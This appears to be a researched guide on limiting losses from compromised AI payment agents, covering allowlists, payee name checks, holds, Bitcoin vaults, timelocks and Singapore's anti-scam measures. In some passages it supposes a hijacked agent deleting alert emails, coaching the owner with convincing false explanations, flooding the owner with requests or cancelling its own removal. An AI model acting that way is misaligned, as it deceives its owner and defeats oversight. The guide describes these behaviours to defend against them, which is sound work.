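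The company therefore needs someone to call the supplier to confirm the change, using a number from an old contract or invoice rather than the one in the email. The agent can prepare the update and keep paying other suppliers in the meantime. Each genuine change requires a phone call, which is little extra work for most companies because suppliers rarely change banks.

### Recipients that pass money on

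An allowlist checks only the first recipient, who may forward the money to someone else. For example, if a bank's allowlist includes the owner's account at an exchange, a compromised agent that also controls the exchange account can move money there from the bank, then send it to the attacker. The bank's allowlist works as intended when it permits the first transfer, so the exchange account needs a restrictive allowlist too.

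In the United Kingdom, this route can also leave a deceived owner without the right to a refund. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. But Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) notes that the requirement doesn't cover payments to crypto exchanges or, generally, payments between two accounts held by the same person.

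On the XRP network, an exchange can give many customers the same address and tell their deposits apart by a number called a destination tag. An allowlist that checks only the address would allow a payment to any customer who shares it, including an attacker. Coinbase's address book can store the tag with the address.

Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can receive and send assets, raise a similar problem. Some contracts swap one token for another and send the result to whatever address the user specifies. If the allowlist checks only the contract's address, an attacker can get the agent to call an approved contract with the attacker's address as the final recipient.

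*Manage Destination Addresses*, from Fireblocks, a crypto wallet provider for businesses, describes a separate allowlist for contracts. This is useful because the owner can approve a contract without treating it as an ordinary recipient. But for contracts that forward assets, the wallet should also check which function the agent calls and where the output goes. If it can't read those details, the owner should assume the contract could pay anyone and rely on a low limit.

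### Agents that look for new sellers

An allowlist suits an agent that pays the same twenty bills every month, but not one that looks for the cheapest replacement part, since the best seller may be one the owner has never used. A seven-day wait for each new recipient would make many of these purchases pointless, and having the owner approve each one on the spot would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

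Allowlists could slow down a business's payments even before it used agents. Fireblocks acknowledges that approving every external address can be cumbersome for a company with many automated payments, and it suggests, among other options, using an API key with administrator permissions. This keeps payments moving, but if the agent holds the key and nobody else has to approve changes to the allowlist, an attacker who controls the agent can approve their own address.

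A better compromise for most owners is to allow unlisted recipients under a much smaller limit. Suppose that in any 24-hour period the agent may send up to $2,000 in total to listed recipients and $50 in total to all others. An attacker who controls the agent for 60 hours could send at most three allowances, or $150, to unlisted accounts. The agent could still waste up to $6,000 on payments to listed recipients, but most of those recipients would return money sent in error.

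This works only if purchases from new sellers are small. An agent that buys $3,000 machines from unfamiliar suppliers needs another arrangement, such as sending the owner a daily batch of proposed sellers to approve. The owner could also list a marketplace instead of its individual sellers, if the marketplace holds the money until delivery. But a marketplace that lets anyone open a shop and collect payment at once is another recipient that passes money on, so listing it would give little protection.

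### Payee name checks

Banks can help check whether a new account belongs to the person the owner means to pay, which an allowlist does not do. In the United Kingdom, they use a service called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer sets up a new payee or changes an existing payee's account number, the customer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name matches the account. The result is a match, a close match or no match, unless the check is unavailable. The customer then decides whether to go ahead.

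The European equivalent is Verification of Payee. Since 9 October 2025, banks and other payment providers have had to check the payee's name against the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, published by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, describes the fraud this check targets. A fraudster gives the name of someone the payer knows but a different account number, and without a name check the payer can't easily tell that the two don't match.

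A name check is weaker than a restrictive allowlist because a customer can ignore the result. Most cryptocurrency transfers also have no direct equivalent of a name check, since a blockchain doesn't record who owns an address.

The most detailed official evidence comes from *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator. The regulator had ordered the six largest banking groups, which handled around 90% of the relevant transfers, to introduce the check. Most of the work was complete by July 2020. The regulator then collected data from the groups covering the third quarter of 2019 to the end of 2020.

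Accidentally misdirected payments began to fall as a share of all payments when the first banks introduced the check, kept falling as more banks joined, and levelled off at the end of 2020. This is good evidence that the check catches typing errors, although banks joined at different times, so no single date separates the periods before and after.

The effect on scams is less clear. The kinds of APP scam that a name check might prevent kept rising in 2020, even relative to the number and value of payments. The regulator thinks they would have risen more without the check. This is plausible, because scams in general grew during the pandemic, but the regulator had no way to test it.

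The change in where the money went was clearer, as fraudsters apparently moved to accounts whose names nobody could check. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, scam payments to providers that had the check fell, while those to providers without it rose. Providers without the check received a greater number of these scams than the six big groups, despite being much smaller.

This shift also affects the best-known estimate of the benefit. Which?, a British consumer group, cites the regulator's 2022 finding that the check reduced the value of APP scams by 10% relative to providers without it. In 2018 the regulator had forecast that the check could prevent about £150 million of losses a year, a figure Which? calls an overestimate.

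Even the 10% may overstate the reduction in total fraud. Suppose two groups of banks each receive 100 scam payments, then one group introduces the check and five of its scam payments move to the other. The group with the check now has 95 and the other has 105, so scams are 9.5% lower at the banks with the check, but the total is still 200. Which? argues instead that patchy coverage limited the benefit and wider adoption would increase it, which could also be true. The check now covers over 99% of UK payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week*, so fraudsters have fewer places to move to, but there is no longer a large group without the check for comparison.

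Frontier Economics found that the value of authorised push payment (APP) scams in Britain was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023. Its study evaluated the reimbursement requirement and the publication of banks' fraud figures. Name checks were already widespread by October 2024, so they are unlikely to explain much of the fall.

Early figures from elsewhere mostly show how often people use the check:

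- In Latvia, the central bank's service handled 57.4 million requests by the end of February 2026. In a survey, 68% of the population had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers.
- In Australia, customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match" result, according to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026).

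Neither figure measures prevented fraud, because a customer who abandons a payment may have misspelled the name, corrected it and paid a minute later. National fraud totals don't yet show how much fraud the check prevents either. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers a year in which the European check was mandatory for only the last twelve weeks.

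### Why people ignore a mismatch

British banks told the Payment Systems Regulator that scammers coach victims to dismiss the name-mismatch warning. Scammers often say that the bank has opened a new "safe" account for the victim, and that the name doesn't match because the account is too new. Other scammers borrow or buy someone else's account that does produce a match.

False alarms make this easier. In the first results from Luxembourg, published by the country's banking association (ABBL) in *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg's financial sector*, 60% of transfers gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match. The check wasn't possible for the other 7%. ABBL says the results depend largely on how accurately customers have recorded their payees' names, so the share of mismatches may fall as people correct those names.

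Fraud is far rarer than "no match" warnings. In the second half of 2024, about 3 in 100,000 credit transfers in the EBA and ECB's data were fraudulent. At Luxembourg's rate of 14%, 100,000 transfers would produce 14,000 warnings. Even if all three frauds triggered a warning, only about one warning in 4,700 would point to a fraud. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different places and periods, but it shows why customers might learn to click through the warnings.

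An owner could instead have the payment software refuse any new payee whose name doesn't match. A scammer can't get past a fixed rule by persuasion, but at Luxembourg's rate the rule would block about one transfer in seven, mostly because of badly recorded names. That is more tolerable if the software checks names only when someone adds a recipient, since the owner then has to correct each name only once.

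The agent should also take the payee's name from the owner's contract or supplier records, and only the account number from the invoice. If it copies both from a fake invoice that names the fraudster's own company, the bank will report a match.

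## Holds and cooling-off periods

The waiting periods that exchanges impose on new addresses are one of four kinds of hold. A different event triggers each kind, so each can stop different thefts.

| Hold on | The wait starts when | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single transaction | Someone requests a payment | Any wrong payment that somebody spots in time | Payments nobody checks |
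| A new recipient | Someone adds the recipient | Payments to an account the attacker has just added | Wrong payments to recipients already on the list |
| A changed password or device | Someone resets the password or registers a new phone | A thief who takes over the account and withdraws at once | A thief who uses existing access |
| A new account | Someone opens the account | A fraudster who pays in stolen money and withdraws it before the victim complains | Thefts from older accounts |

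A hold after a password change does little against a compromised agent, because an attacker who steers the agent already has access and doesn't need to reset the password. The owner can get similar protection by starting a hold whenever someone issues the agent a new key or connects it to another account. New-account holds mostly protect people other than the account holder, and they matter for agents mainly if the agent can open accounts itself.

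A universal hold applies to every action of a given kind, while a suspicion-based hold applies only when the bank's or exchange's software flags an action. Suppose an account makes 1,000 payments a year and one is a theft. A universal hold delays 999 legitimate payments but always gives the owner a chance to stop the theft. A suspicion-based hold that wrongly flags 2% of legitimate payments delays only about 20 of them, but the owner has no chance to stop the theft if the software misses it.

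The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written by the consultancy Axiom Economics, leans towards targeting risky payments. It argues that slowing legitimate payments has an economic cost and that constant warnings lose their effect, as with false alarms from name checks. But software may not flag a compromised agent whose payments look like its normal work. A fixed rule, such as holding every payment above $500, partly avoids both problems because it doesn't delay small payments or depend on a risk score that an attacker could learn to keep low. The owner still needs a cap on total payments per period to limit a theft split into payments of $499.

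### What has to happen during the wait

A hold prevents a loss only if all of these things happen:

1. A notice reaches someone through a channel the agent can't silence.
2. That person reads it before the wait ends.
3. They recognise that the payment is harmful.
4. They can cancel it.

If nobody is watching, the hold only postpones the loss.

Alpaca, a brokerage, emails customers about each new withdrawal address and blocks withdrawals to it for 24 hours. An agent that manages the owner's inbox could delete that email, so a notification on a phone the agent can't access is safer. The bank or exchange should also write the notice from the transaction data, since a compromised agent could describe a theft as a routine bill.

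Some of the best-documented failures come from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Members of a DAO vote on how its blockchain programs should work and spend its money, using tokens that anyone can usually buy. Voting stays open for days, which gives members a chance to stop a theft, much as a hold does. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on DAOs (not the survey of agent payments with the same short title), describes an attack on one called Synthetify. Over two months, the attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals to see whether anyone was paying attention. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition in October 2023 because nobody checked it during the seven-day voting period.

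At Tornado Cash, another DAO, members reviewed a proposal in May 2023, but the attacker who submitted it changed its code after they approved it. The proposal was a copy of one they had accepted before, with an added function that could destroy the proposal's program. The attacker used that function and then put malicious code in the program's place. A hold therefore has to fix exactly what will happen when it ends. For an ordinary payment, fixing the amount and the full address is enough. For a call to a smart contract, the reviewer also needs to know whether anyone can change the contract's code during the hold.

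The power to cancel seems to help, if someone uses it. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) looked at ten attacks in which someone acquired enough tokens to try to force a proposal through. Five failed, and in each a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. In one of the successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, someone also had a veto but didn't use it. Ten attacks is a small sample, and groups that appoint someone to cancel proposals may also be more careful in other ways.

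The owner should cancel a withdrawal at the bank or wallet rather than by telling the agent to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes software tests in which a worker program had already prepared an action when the cancellation arrived. The action went through even though the worker acknowledged the cancellation, and blocking the worker from getting new permissions didn't prevent the action either. The action failed only when the system that carried it out had its own barrier.

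Cancelling also takes time. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent's $50,000 trade has to wait 64 blocks (batches of transactions that a blockchain records together), and a revocation of the agent's permission takes 20 blocks to become final. If the owner revokes permission at block 5, the revocation is final well before the trade can go ahead, but if she waits until block 50, it isn't final until block 70, which may be too late. She therefore has only 44 blocks to react. At Ethereum's pace of one block every 12 seconds, that is less than nine minutes, too short for a person who isn't already looking at the screen.

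*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for refundable purchases by agents, divides this kind of margin into four parts: the time to send a transaction, the time until a block includes it, the time until it is final, and an allowance for clock errors. The proposal uses the margin for collecting payments, but an owner who wants to cancel a payment needs the same margin. The waiting period has to be longer than this margin plus the time the owner needs to notice the problem.

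### How long a hold should last

Suppose half of owners would notice a harmful request within six hours, half of the rest within the next six hours, and so on. This is an exponential curve. If r is the chance that an owner who reads the notice recognises the harm, and cancelling is instant, a hold of t hours stops the payment with probability

**r × (1 − 2^(−t/6))**

The table uses two invented values of r. The higher value might fit a theft the owner does not know about, and the lower value might fit a scam in which the owner has already been convinced.

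| Length of hold | Owners who notice in time | Payments stopped if 90% recognise the harm | Payments stopped if 20% recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 10% | 2% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 24 hours | 94% | 84% | 19% |
| 48 hours | 99.6% | 90% | 20% |

On this curve, most of the gain from a hold comes in the first day. A second day adds about five percentage points in the better case and one in the worse case, so beyond 24 hours a clearer notice would probably help more than a longer wait. If two people get the notice independently, a 12-hour hold gives a 94% chance that at least one of them notices, the same as a 24-hour hold with one person. The gain would be smaller if the two live together and sleep at the same time.

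Real noticing times have a longer tail than an exponential curve. According to PYMNTS's *If You Were a Victim of Payment Fraud, Would You Know?*, 38% of payment-fraud victims found out on the same day and another 38% in less than a week, but 24% took at least eight days, some of them more than a month. An exponential curve that reaches 38% after one day would reach about 96% after seven, compared with 76% here, probably because some people check their accounts daily and others hardly ever do. These victims had no hold to warn them, and an alert about a pending withdrawal should get a faster response than a line on a statement. But even after discovering the fraud, only 43% reported it the same day.

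How quickly victims suspect fraud also depends on the type of fraud. *Scams Real cases real consequences* (2025), from Ireland's consumer protection authority, the CCPC, describes 30 cases. In 21 of them, the victim suspected fraud within a few days. Victims of hacked accounts and card skimming noticed immediately or within hours, while victims in two cryptocurrency cases took up to three months to suspect fraud. One family discovered about €3,300 of withdrawals within hours because a banking app sent a notification. The sample is small and includes only people who contacted the authority.

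When a compromised agent steals money, as when an account is hacked, the owner never asked for the payment. But someone whose agent pays bills all week is used to payments they didn't personally request, so an unfamiliar one is less alarming. The notice should point out what is unusual, such as a recipient the agent has never paid before.

A hold on every payment also lowers the loss that a period cap allows. If the owner takes T hours to stop the agent and cancels everything still pending, only payments that the agent requested at least H hours earlier have left, where H is the length of the hold. The earlier bound then becomes

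**min(B, L × ⌈(T − H)/W⌉)**

or zero if the owner acts before the first hold ends. With a cap of $2,000 per 24 hours and a detection time of 60 hours, a 24-hour hold reduces the possible loss from $6,000 to $4,000. If nobody looks at the account for 30 days, an attacker still empties the whole $50,000, just one day later.

The owner can choose what happens when nobody responds to a hold. With most holds, the payment goes through unless someone cancels it. In *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, a held action goes ahead only if a person approves it, and the owner can set a time limit after which it counts as rejected. When someone approves the action, the software checks the agent's permissions again, because they may have changed during the wait.

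Refusing a held payment when the owner doesn't respond protects an owner who is away, but it also blocks legitimate payments. One sensible arrangement is to approve unanswered payments up to an amount the owner could afford to lose and refuse anything larger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents in general, the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should need beforehand.

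### Bitcoin vaults

No bank can hold a Bitcoin withdrawal, so the network itself has to enforce the wait. In 2016, Möser, Eyal and Sirer, in *Bitcoin Covenants*, proposed a way to do this, called a vault. It has two keys and works as follows:

1. The owner sends coins to the vault and keeps the recovery key in a separate place, preferably offline.
2. To withdraw, someone signs with the vault key. The withdrawal appears on the public ledger, but the coins can't move on for a set time. The paper's example is 100 blocks, or about 17 hours.
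3. During that time, anyone with the recovery key can cancel the withdrawal and send the coins to a new output with the same restrictions, which restarts the wait.
4. If nobody cancels, the coins become free to spend.

An owner could give the agent the vault key and keep the recovery key. A compromised agent could then start a withdrawal, but the owner or someone they trust would have 17 hours to cancel it before it completed.

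If a thief steals both keys, the owner can still cancel the thief's withdrawals, but the thief can also cancel the owner's. Möser and colleagues warn that the thief might then offer to release the coins for a share of them. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) describes a recovery key that can also destroy the coins. Destroying them leaves both the thief and the owner with nothing, so this option only helps by making theft less attractive.

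As Hacking Distributed explains, a vault's owner first moves coins from the vault to their own everyday wallet, then pays sellers from there. The vault therefore doesn't let buyers take back those payments. This arrangement suits an agent well because the agent can spend a small balance in the everyday wallet immediately, while the owner's savings stay subject to the hold.

The original proposal needs a new instruction in Bitcoin's programming language. Lillian Wang compares later designs in *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* and concludes that the most practical vaults under Bitcoin's current rules use transactions signed in advance. The owner creates a temporary key, signs the permitted transactions with it, and deletes it so that nobody can sign a different one. In the design from *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020), the coins can go to a preset address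 after the wait, or immediately to a recovery wallet that requires several keys.

These vaults are inconvenient. The network can't check that the owner deleted the temporary key. The owner has to store the signed transactions safely, because losing them can make the coins impossible to spend. The owner also has to choose the withdrawal amount when creating the vault.

Wang also points out that some designs don't specify where the money is going until the wait is over, so a theft looks like a normal withdrawal until the coins leave. BIP 443, a proposed change to Bitcoin, would allow vaults that require the destination to be specified at the start of the wait. A monitoring program running around the clock, known as a watchtower, could then compare the destination with the owner's allowlist and send the coins to a recovery address if it didn't match. If the recovery transaction can pay only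 the owner's preset address, a faulty watchtower might delay a payment but couldn't steal the money.

### Smart-contract timelocks

On blockchains that support smart contracts, a timelock can delay any action a contract takes, including a payment. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the documentation for reusable code on the Stellar blockchain, describes three roles. A proposer schedules an action, a canceller can stop it while it waits, and an executor carries it out once the minimum delay has passed. A proposer can schedule a cancelled action again, but the timer restarts.

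OpenZeppelin's default settings would be risky with an agent as a proposer, because they make every initial proposer a canceller too. If the timelock manages its own roles, as it does by default, the owner has to schedule a compromised agent's removal and wait out the delay, during which the agent can cancel the removal. The owner should therefore take away the agent's canceller role before giving the agent access to any money.

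Maple Finance's *Governor Timelock* recommends that one group propose and execute actions and a separate security group have the power to cancel them. The security group can't cancel proposals that change the roles, so it can't block its own removal.

The number of people needed to cancel also matters. At Aave, a large lending service, six of ten keyholders had to sign to cancel a proposal, according to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023). If each of ten people independently had a 50% chance of responding within six hours, there would be a 38% chance that at least six responded in time and a 99.9% chance that at least one did. Letting any one person cancel protects better against theft, but it also lets one careless or hostile person block legitimate payments.

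Pahari and colleagues studied 48 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), 24 of which voted on the blockchain. Nine of those 24 let a proposal take effect as soon as it passed, while the rest had delays of one to three days. A delay gives people time to cancel a proposal and lets users withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect.

The cryptocurrency platform Drift removed its timelocks a few days before a theft on 1 April 2026. The attackers had already obtained approval for the transactions they needed to take control. They then made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes, worth about $285 million, according to *Explained*, by the security firm Halborn. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from Solana* (Garcia, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure. Halborn says that without the delay, Drift's security council had no time to detect and reverse the malicious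 transactions. Nobody could realistically have responded within 12 minutes. A timelock would have given the council longer, but it might not have saved the money, because someone would still have had to recognise what the transactions did.

### Urgent payments and falling markets

A hold can make an owner miss a rent deadline or lose a purchase to another buyer. Scheduled bills are easier to handle because the agent can request the payment early, such as two days before rent is due on the first. For small urgent purchases, the owner can keep a limited balance outside the hold.

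An emergency route around the hold is more dangerous. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, had a function that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion within a single transaction, used it to get that majority, and passed a malicious proposal at once. *SoK* puts the damage at about $182 million. An emergency route, if the owner needs one, should have its own low limit and require approval from someone other than the agent.

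Holds are harder to apply to trading agents, which may need to move funds quickly. Suppose an owner borrows $6,000 against $10,000 of cryptocurrency, and the lender sells the cryptocurrency if its value falls below $7,500. If the market drops 20% overnight, the agent may have only minutes to add more cryptocurrency before the lender sells. A 24-hour hold would stop the agent from adding it in time, and the owner might lose more from the forced sale than from many thefts.

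The owner could exempt transfers to their own loan account from the hold. The money would still belong to the owner, so the exemption adds little risk if withdrawals from the loan account have their own hold. Borrowing less would also give the agent more time. But if an agent's strategy depends on moving money between unfamiliar services within minutes, a hold isn't practical, and the owner has to rely on keeping the balance small.

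### Weekends and flooded queues

Attackers can choose a time when nobody is likely to be looking. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research plan for the Cardano blockchain's voting system, identifies weekends, holidays and busy periods as times when a harmful proposal might pass more easily, but leaves for future research whether turnout actually drops then. The risk is at least as great with agents, because software can act while its owner sleeps.

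A hold should last longer than the longest normal absence of the person monitoring it, or someone else should cover while they are away. A 24-hour hold that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends on Saturday evening, before anyone returns to the office. A 72-hour hold ends at 6 p.m. on Monday, which leaves a full working day to respond. Blockchain congestion can make cancelling slower and more expensive, so the owner should keep enough funds ready to pay the fee.

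An attacker can also hide a theft among harmless requests. If a compromised agent submits 400 payments and the owner spends 20 seconds on each, checking them takes more than two hours. *SoK* notes that many DAOs allow only one active proposal per account, but that an attacker may get around this limit with several accounts. For agents, the cap on pending requests should therefore apply to the owner's whole account rather than to each agent or key. The owner needs a single control that freezes the agent and cancels everything pending. Otherwise the agent could resubmit requests faster than the owner could cancel them.

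### Scammers who coach victims through the wait

A cooling-off period is a hold meant to let the person who requested a payment reconsider. It should work best against scams that rush the victim. In 20 in-depth interviews, Which? found that victims were often stressed, tired or distracted at the time of the scam. More than half of scam payments are made within 24 hours, according to PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank*, which reports on research commissioned by the payments company Block. The Payment Systems Regulator's report recommends giving people time to deliberate, though it notes that there is less research on whether such interventions work outside experiments.

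A scammer who is willing to wait could tell the victim that a 24-hour hold is normal. Which?'s *The psychology of scams* describes a similar tactic, in which scammers coach victims past a bank's warnings.

Victims also often discover a scam because something goes wrong after they pay. One man in the CCPC's report sent €20,000 to a supposed investment firm and realised within a few days, when no funds appeared in his crypto wallet. If his bank had held the payment, the empty wallet would not have made him suspicious, because the money wouldn't have left yet. Data on how quickly victims notice a scam after paying may therefore overstate how many would cancel during a hold. Recognising a fraud also doesn't always stop a victim from paying. A woman in the same report knew she had paid €7,500 to a fake employer, but paid another €2,500 in the hope of getting her money released.

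A cooling-off period for an agent's payment is useful only if someone else checks the payment during the wait, or if a separate program compares it with records an attacker couldn't change. If a planted instruction is still in the agent's conversation or memory, asking the agent again the next day will probably get the same answer. Even a simple check of the wallet's balance before release might have caught Lobstar Wilde's mistake.

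A compromised agent could also coach the owner as a scammer would. An owner who sees an unfamiliar pending payment may ask the agent what it is for, and the agent may give a convincing explanation. The owner should check the original contract or call the supplier instead.

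## What happened where holds and limits were introduced

Since 2022, Singapore's banks have made customers wait after certain account changes, and the police publish scam losses every six months. India proposed a one-hour hold on larger transfers in April 2026 but dropped it from its draft rules in November. Britain lets banks delay suspicious payments. All three countries introduced other anti-fraud measures at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much any one hold achieved.

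### Singapore's 12-hour wait

Singapore's rules followed a wave of phishing scams in December 2021, in which thieves tricked bank customers into giving away passwords and codes. OCBC, one of the country's largest banks, already blocked riskier transactions for a time after a customer set up a new device. The bank responded to the scams by extending that period, according to Finextra's *MAS to lay down further measures to strengthen response to phishing scams*.

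In January 2022 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, announced measures for all banks. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS announce measures to bolster digital banking security* lists among them a delay of at least 12 hours before a new soft token becomes active. A soft token is software on a phone that approves payments. The banks also had to remove clickable links from emails and text messages to retail customers, set the default threshold for transfer alerts at S$100 or lower, and send a notice to the existing phone number or email address when someone asked to change it.

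The delay gives the customer half a day to notice that a thief is setting up a token on another phone. It doesn't affect payments that a scammer persuades the customer to make from their own phone.

The police figures don't show a clear effect on total losses. The table uses the latest figures from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), and the average is calculated from them.

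| First half of | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) | Average loss per case (S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13,576 | 342.1 | 25,200 |
| 2023 | 22,853 | 309.4 | 13,500 |
| 2024 | 26,563 | 522.4 | 19,700 |
| 2025 | 19,644 | 500.2 | 25,500 |
| 2026 | 16,821 | 410.6 | 24,400 |

The average loss fell by almost half between 2022 and 2023, but the number of cases rose by 68%. Thousands of additional small scams would lower the average even if large thefts continued as before. The table has no figures from before the 12-hour delay. Even if it did, a drop in phishing could be due to the ban on clickable links rather than the delay.

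Scam losses in Singapore then reached a record S$1.1 billion in 2024, about 70% more than in 2023. Chua (2025), in *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*, reports that cryptocurrency's share of losses rose from 6.8% to almost 25%, which accounts for about half of the year's increase. Some scammers may have switched to cryptocurrency because bank transfers had become harder, but crypto scams could also have grown for other reasons.

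The Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) reports that scams using malicious software did fall notably that year, and largely credits measures by the government, banks and telecoms companies. A delay on new devices might be expected to help against these scams, but the police credit the measures as a group.

### A 24-hour hold on emptied accounts

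On 15 October 2025, Singapore's seven major retail banks added a hold for accounts that someone is emptying quickly. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes the rule, which covers current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000. If a digital payment, together with withdrawals over the previous 24 hours, would take out more than half the balance, the bank either rejects the payment or holds it for 24 hours. The same applies to every later payment from the account, apart from exempt ones such as recurring payments and bills.

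The bank notifies the customer immediately, and the customer can cancel during the wait. If nobody does anything, the payment goes through. A customer in a hurry can verify the payment at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank.

A thief can still take a lot without triggering this rule. From an account with S$200,000, they could send S$100,000 at once, since that is exactly half. If the bank measures the next day's payments against the remaining balance, they could send another S$50,000 a little over 24 hours later. A fixed daily cap of S$2,000 would limit the loss over the same period to S$4,000, though it would also block many legitimate payments. The banks have other fraud checks that might stop the first transfer.

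The hold soon delayed legitimate payments too. One customer wrote to The Straits Times asking banks to exempt transfers to a person's own accounts at other banks. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that some scams move money between the victim's own accounts before sending it on, and that a bank can't confirm who owns an account at another bank. An allowlist has the same weakness when an approved recipient can pass money on.

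Fintech News Singapore reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) was reviewing the safeguards to avoid slowing legitimate payments unnecessarily. In MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), its chairman told parliament that a "substantial number" of the payments that banks flag turn out to be legitimate. He gave no percentage, so the delays to customers are hard to compare with the fraud prevented.

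### Losses after the hold began

Reported scam losses fell 17.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and the number of cases fell 14.4%. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell more sharply, by 24.5%, as one would expect from a hold that protects large balances.

However, the police often revise their figures upwards. They initially put losses for the first half of 2024 at S$385.6 million, then raised the figure to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). The figure for the first half of 2025 has since risen from S$456.4 million to S$500.2 million, which reduces the fall between the two periods from 12.6% to 4.3%.

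If the police raise the 2026 figure by the same proportion as the 2025 one, the latest fall will be about 10% instead of 17.9%. It is therefore better to compare first published figures with each other, or to wait a year before judging a new control.

The timing of the decline is also uncertain. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at S$913.1 million. Subtracting the first half leaves between S$413 million and S$457 million for the second half, depending on which first-half figure is right. Losses in the first half of 2026, at S$410.6 million, were between 1% and 10% lower than that. If the true figure is near 1%, most of the decline came in the second half of 2025, when the hold operated for only the last 11 weeks.

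Losses also fell mostly because there were fewer cases, as the average loss per case fell by only 4%. A hold mainly reduces the amount a victim loses after a scammer has reached them, while other measures can stop scammers from reaching people at all. Cases that began with a phone call fell from 3,206 to 1,631, accounting for more than half of the net fall in all cases. In those six months, telecoms companies blocked over 70 million potential scam calls, and a growing number of customers could choose to block all calls from abroad.

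Singapore also took other measures against scams around that time. In October 2025 it began restricting the bank accounts and phone lines of people who had helped scammers move money, and at the end of December it introduced caning for scam offences. The police took down 52,200 scam-related websites in the first half of 2026, up from 30,200 a year earlier. The government also ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams. The Singapore Police Force credits "multiple factors" for the improvement, and the totals can't support a much more specific explanation.

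### Which scams became less costly

The average loss per case changed very differently across scam types. The table shows the police figures for losses divided by the number of cases.

| Type of scam | Average loss, first half of 2025 (S$) | Average loss, first half of 2026 (S$) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 8,000 | 3,100 | −61% |
| Fake jobs | 23,600 | 15,500 | −34% |
| Impersonating officials | 75,000 | 66,600 | −11% |
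| Fake investments | 66,500 | 75,300 | +13% |
| Business email compromise | 125,000 | 218,700 | +75% |

The phishing figures are the best evidence here that bank controls helped. Call blocking and website takedowns should mostly reduce the number of victims, but phishing cases fell by only 18% while the average loss fell by 61%. Something probably limited how much thieves could take after they got a password or code. Holds, waiting periods, better fraud detection and lower transfer limits are all plausible causes. A few very large cases in early 2025 could also explain part of the drop in the average loss.

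The average loss per fake-investment case rose. Victims typically discover these scams only when they try to withdraw their supposed profits, long after a 24-hour hold has ended.

Business email compromise covers invoice scams and fake payment requests from managers. Total losses from these scams nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. A hold on transfers that drain an account would miss many of these payments, even if it covered company accounts, because one supplier's invoice seldom takes half of a company's balance. An allowlist of account numbers targets invoice scams much more directly.

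The share of cases in which victims made the transfer themselves rose from 78.8% to 80.8%. The number of these cases fell by about 12%, while the number of other cases fell by about 22%. This is consistent with controls working better against account takeover than against deception, though better password protection would have the same effect. The two-point rise may not be a trend, because the share for the whole of 2025 was higher than in either of these half-years, at 81.8% according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

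### Cash, gold and locked savings

The 24-hour hold applies to payments through banking apps and websites, not to withdrawals at cash machines or branches, so scammers can ask victims to withdraw money and hand it over. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) describes a trend of victims giving gold bars to criminals. In 2026 the police were still reporting handovers of cash, gold and luxury watches, and were training staff at banks and gold dealers to intervene.

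Some of this began before October 2025, so the hold can't be the only cause. Cases of scammers impersonating officials, the type in which the police most often mention handovers, more than doubled in 2025 and then declined. Cash handovers don't explain the fall in total losses either, if victims report them. But they make claims about prevented losses hard to interpret, because a victim whose bank blocks a transfer may withdraw the money the next day.

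The Association of Banks in Singapore says that security measures at the major banks prevented S$78 million of losses in the first seven months of 2025. That period ended before the 24-hour hold began, so the figure isn't evidence that the hold works.

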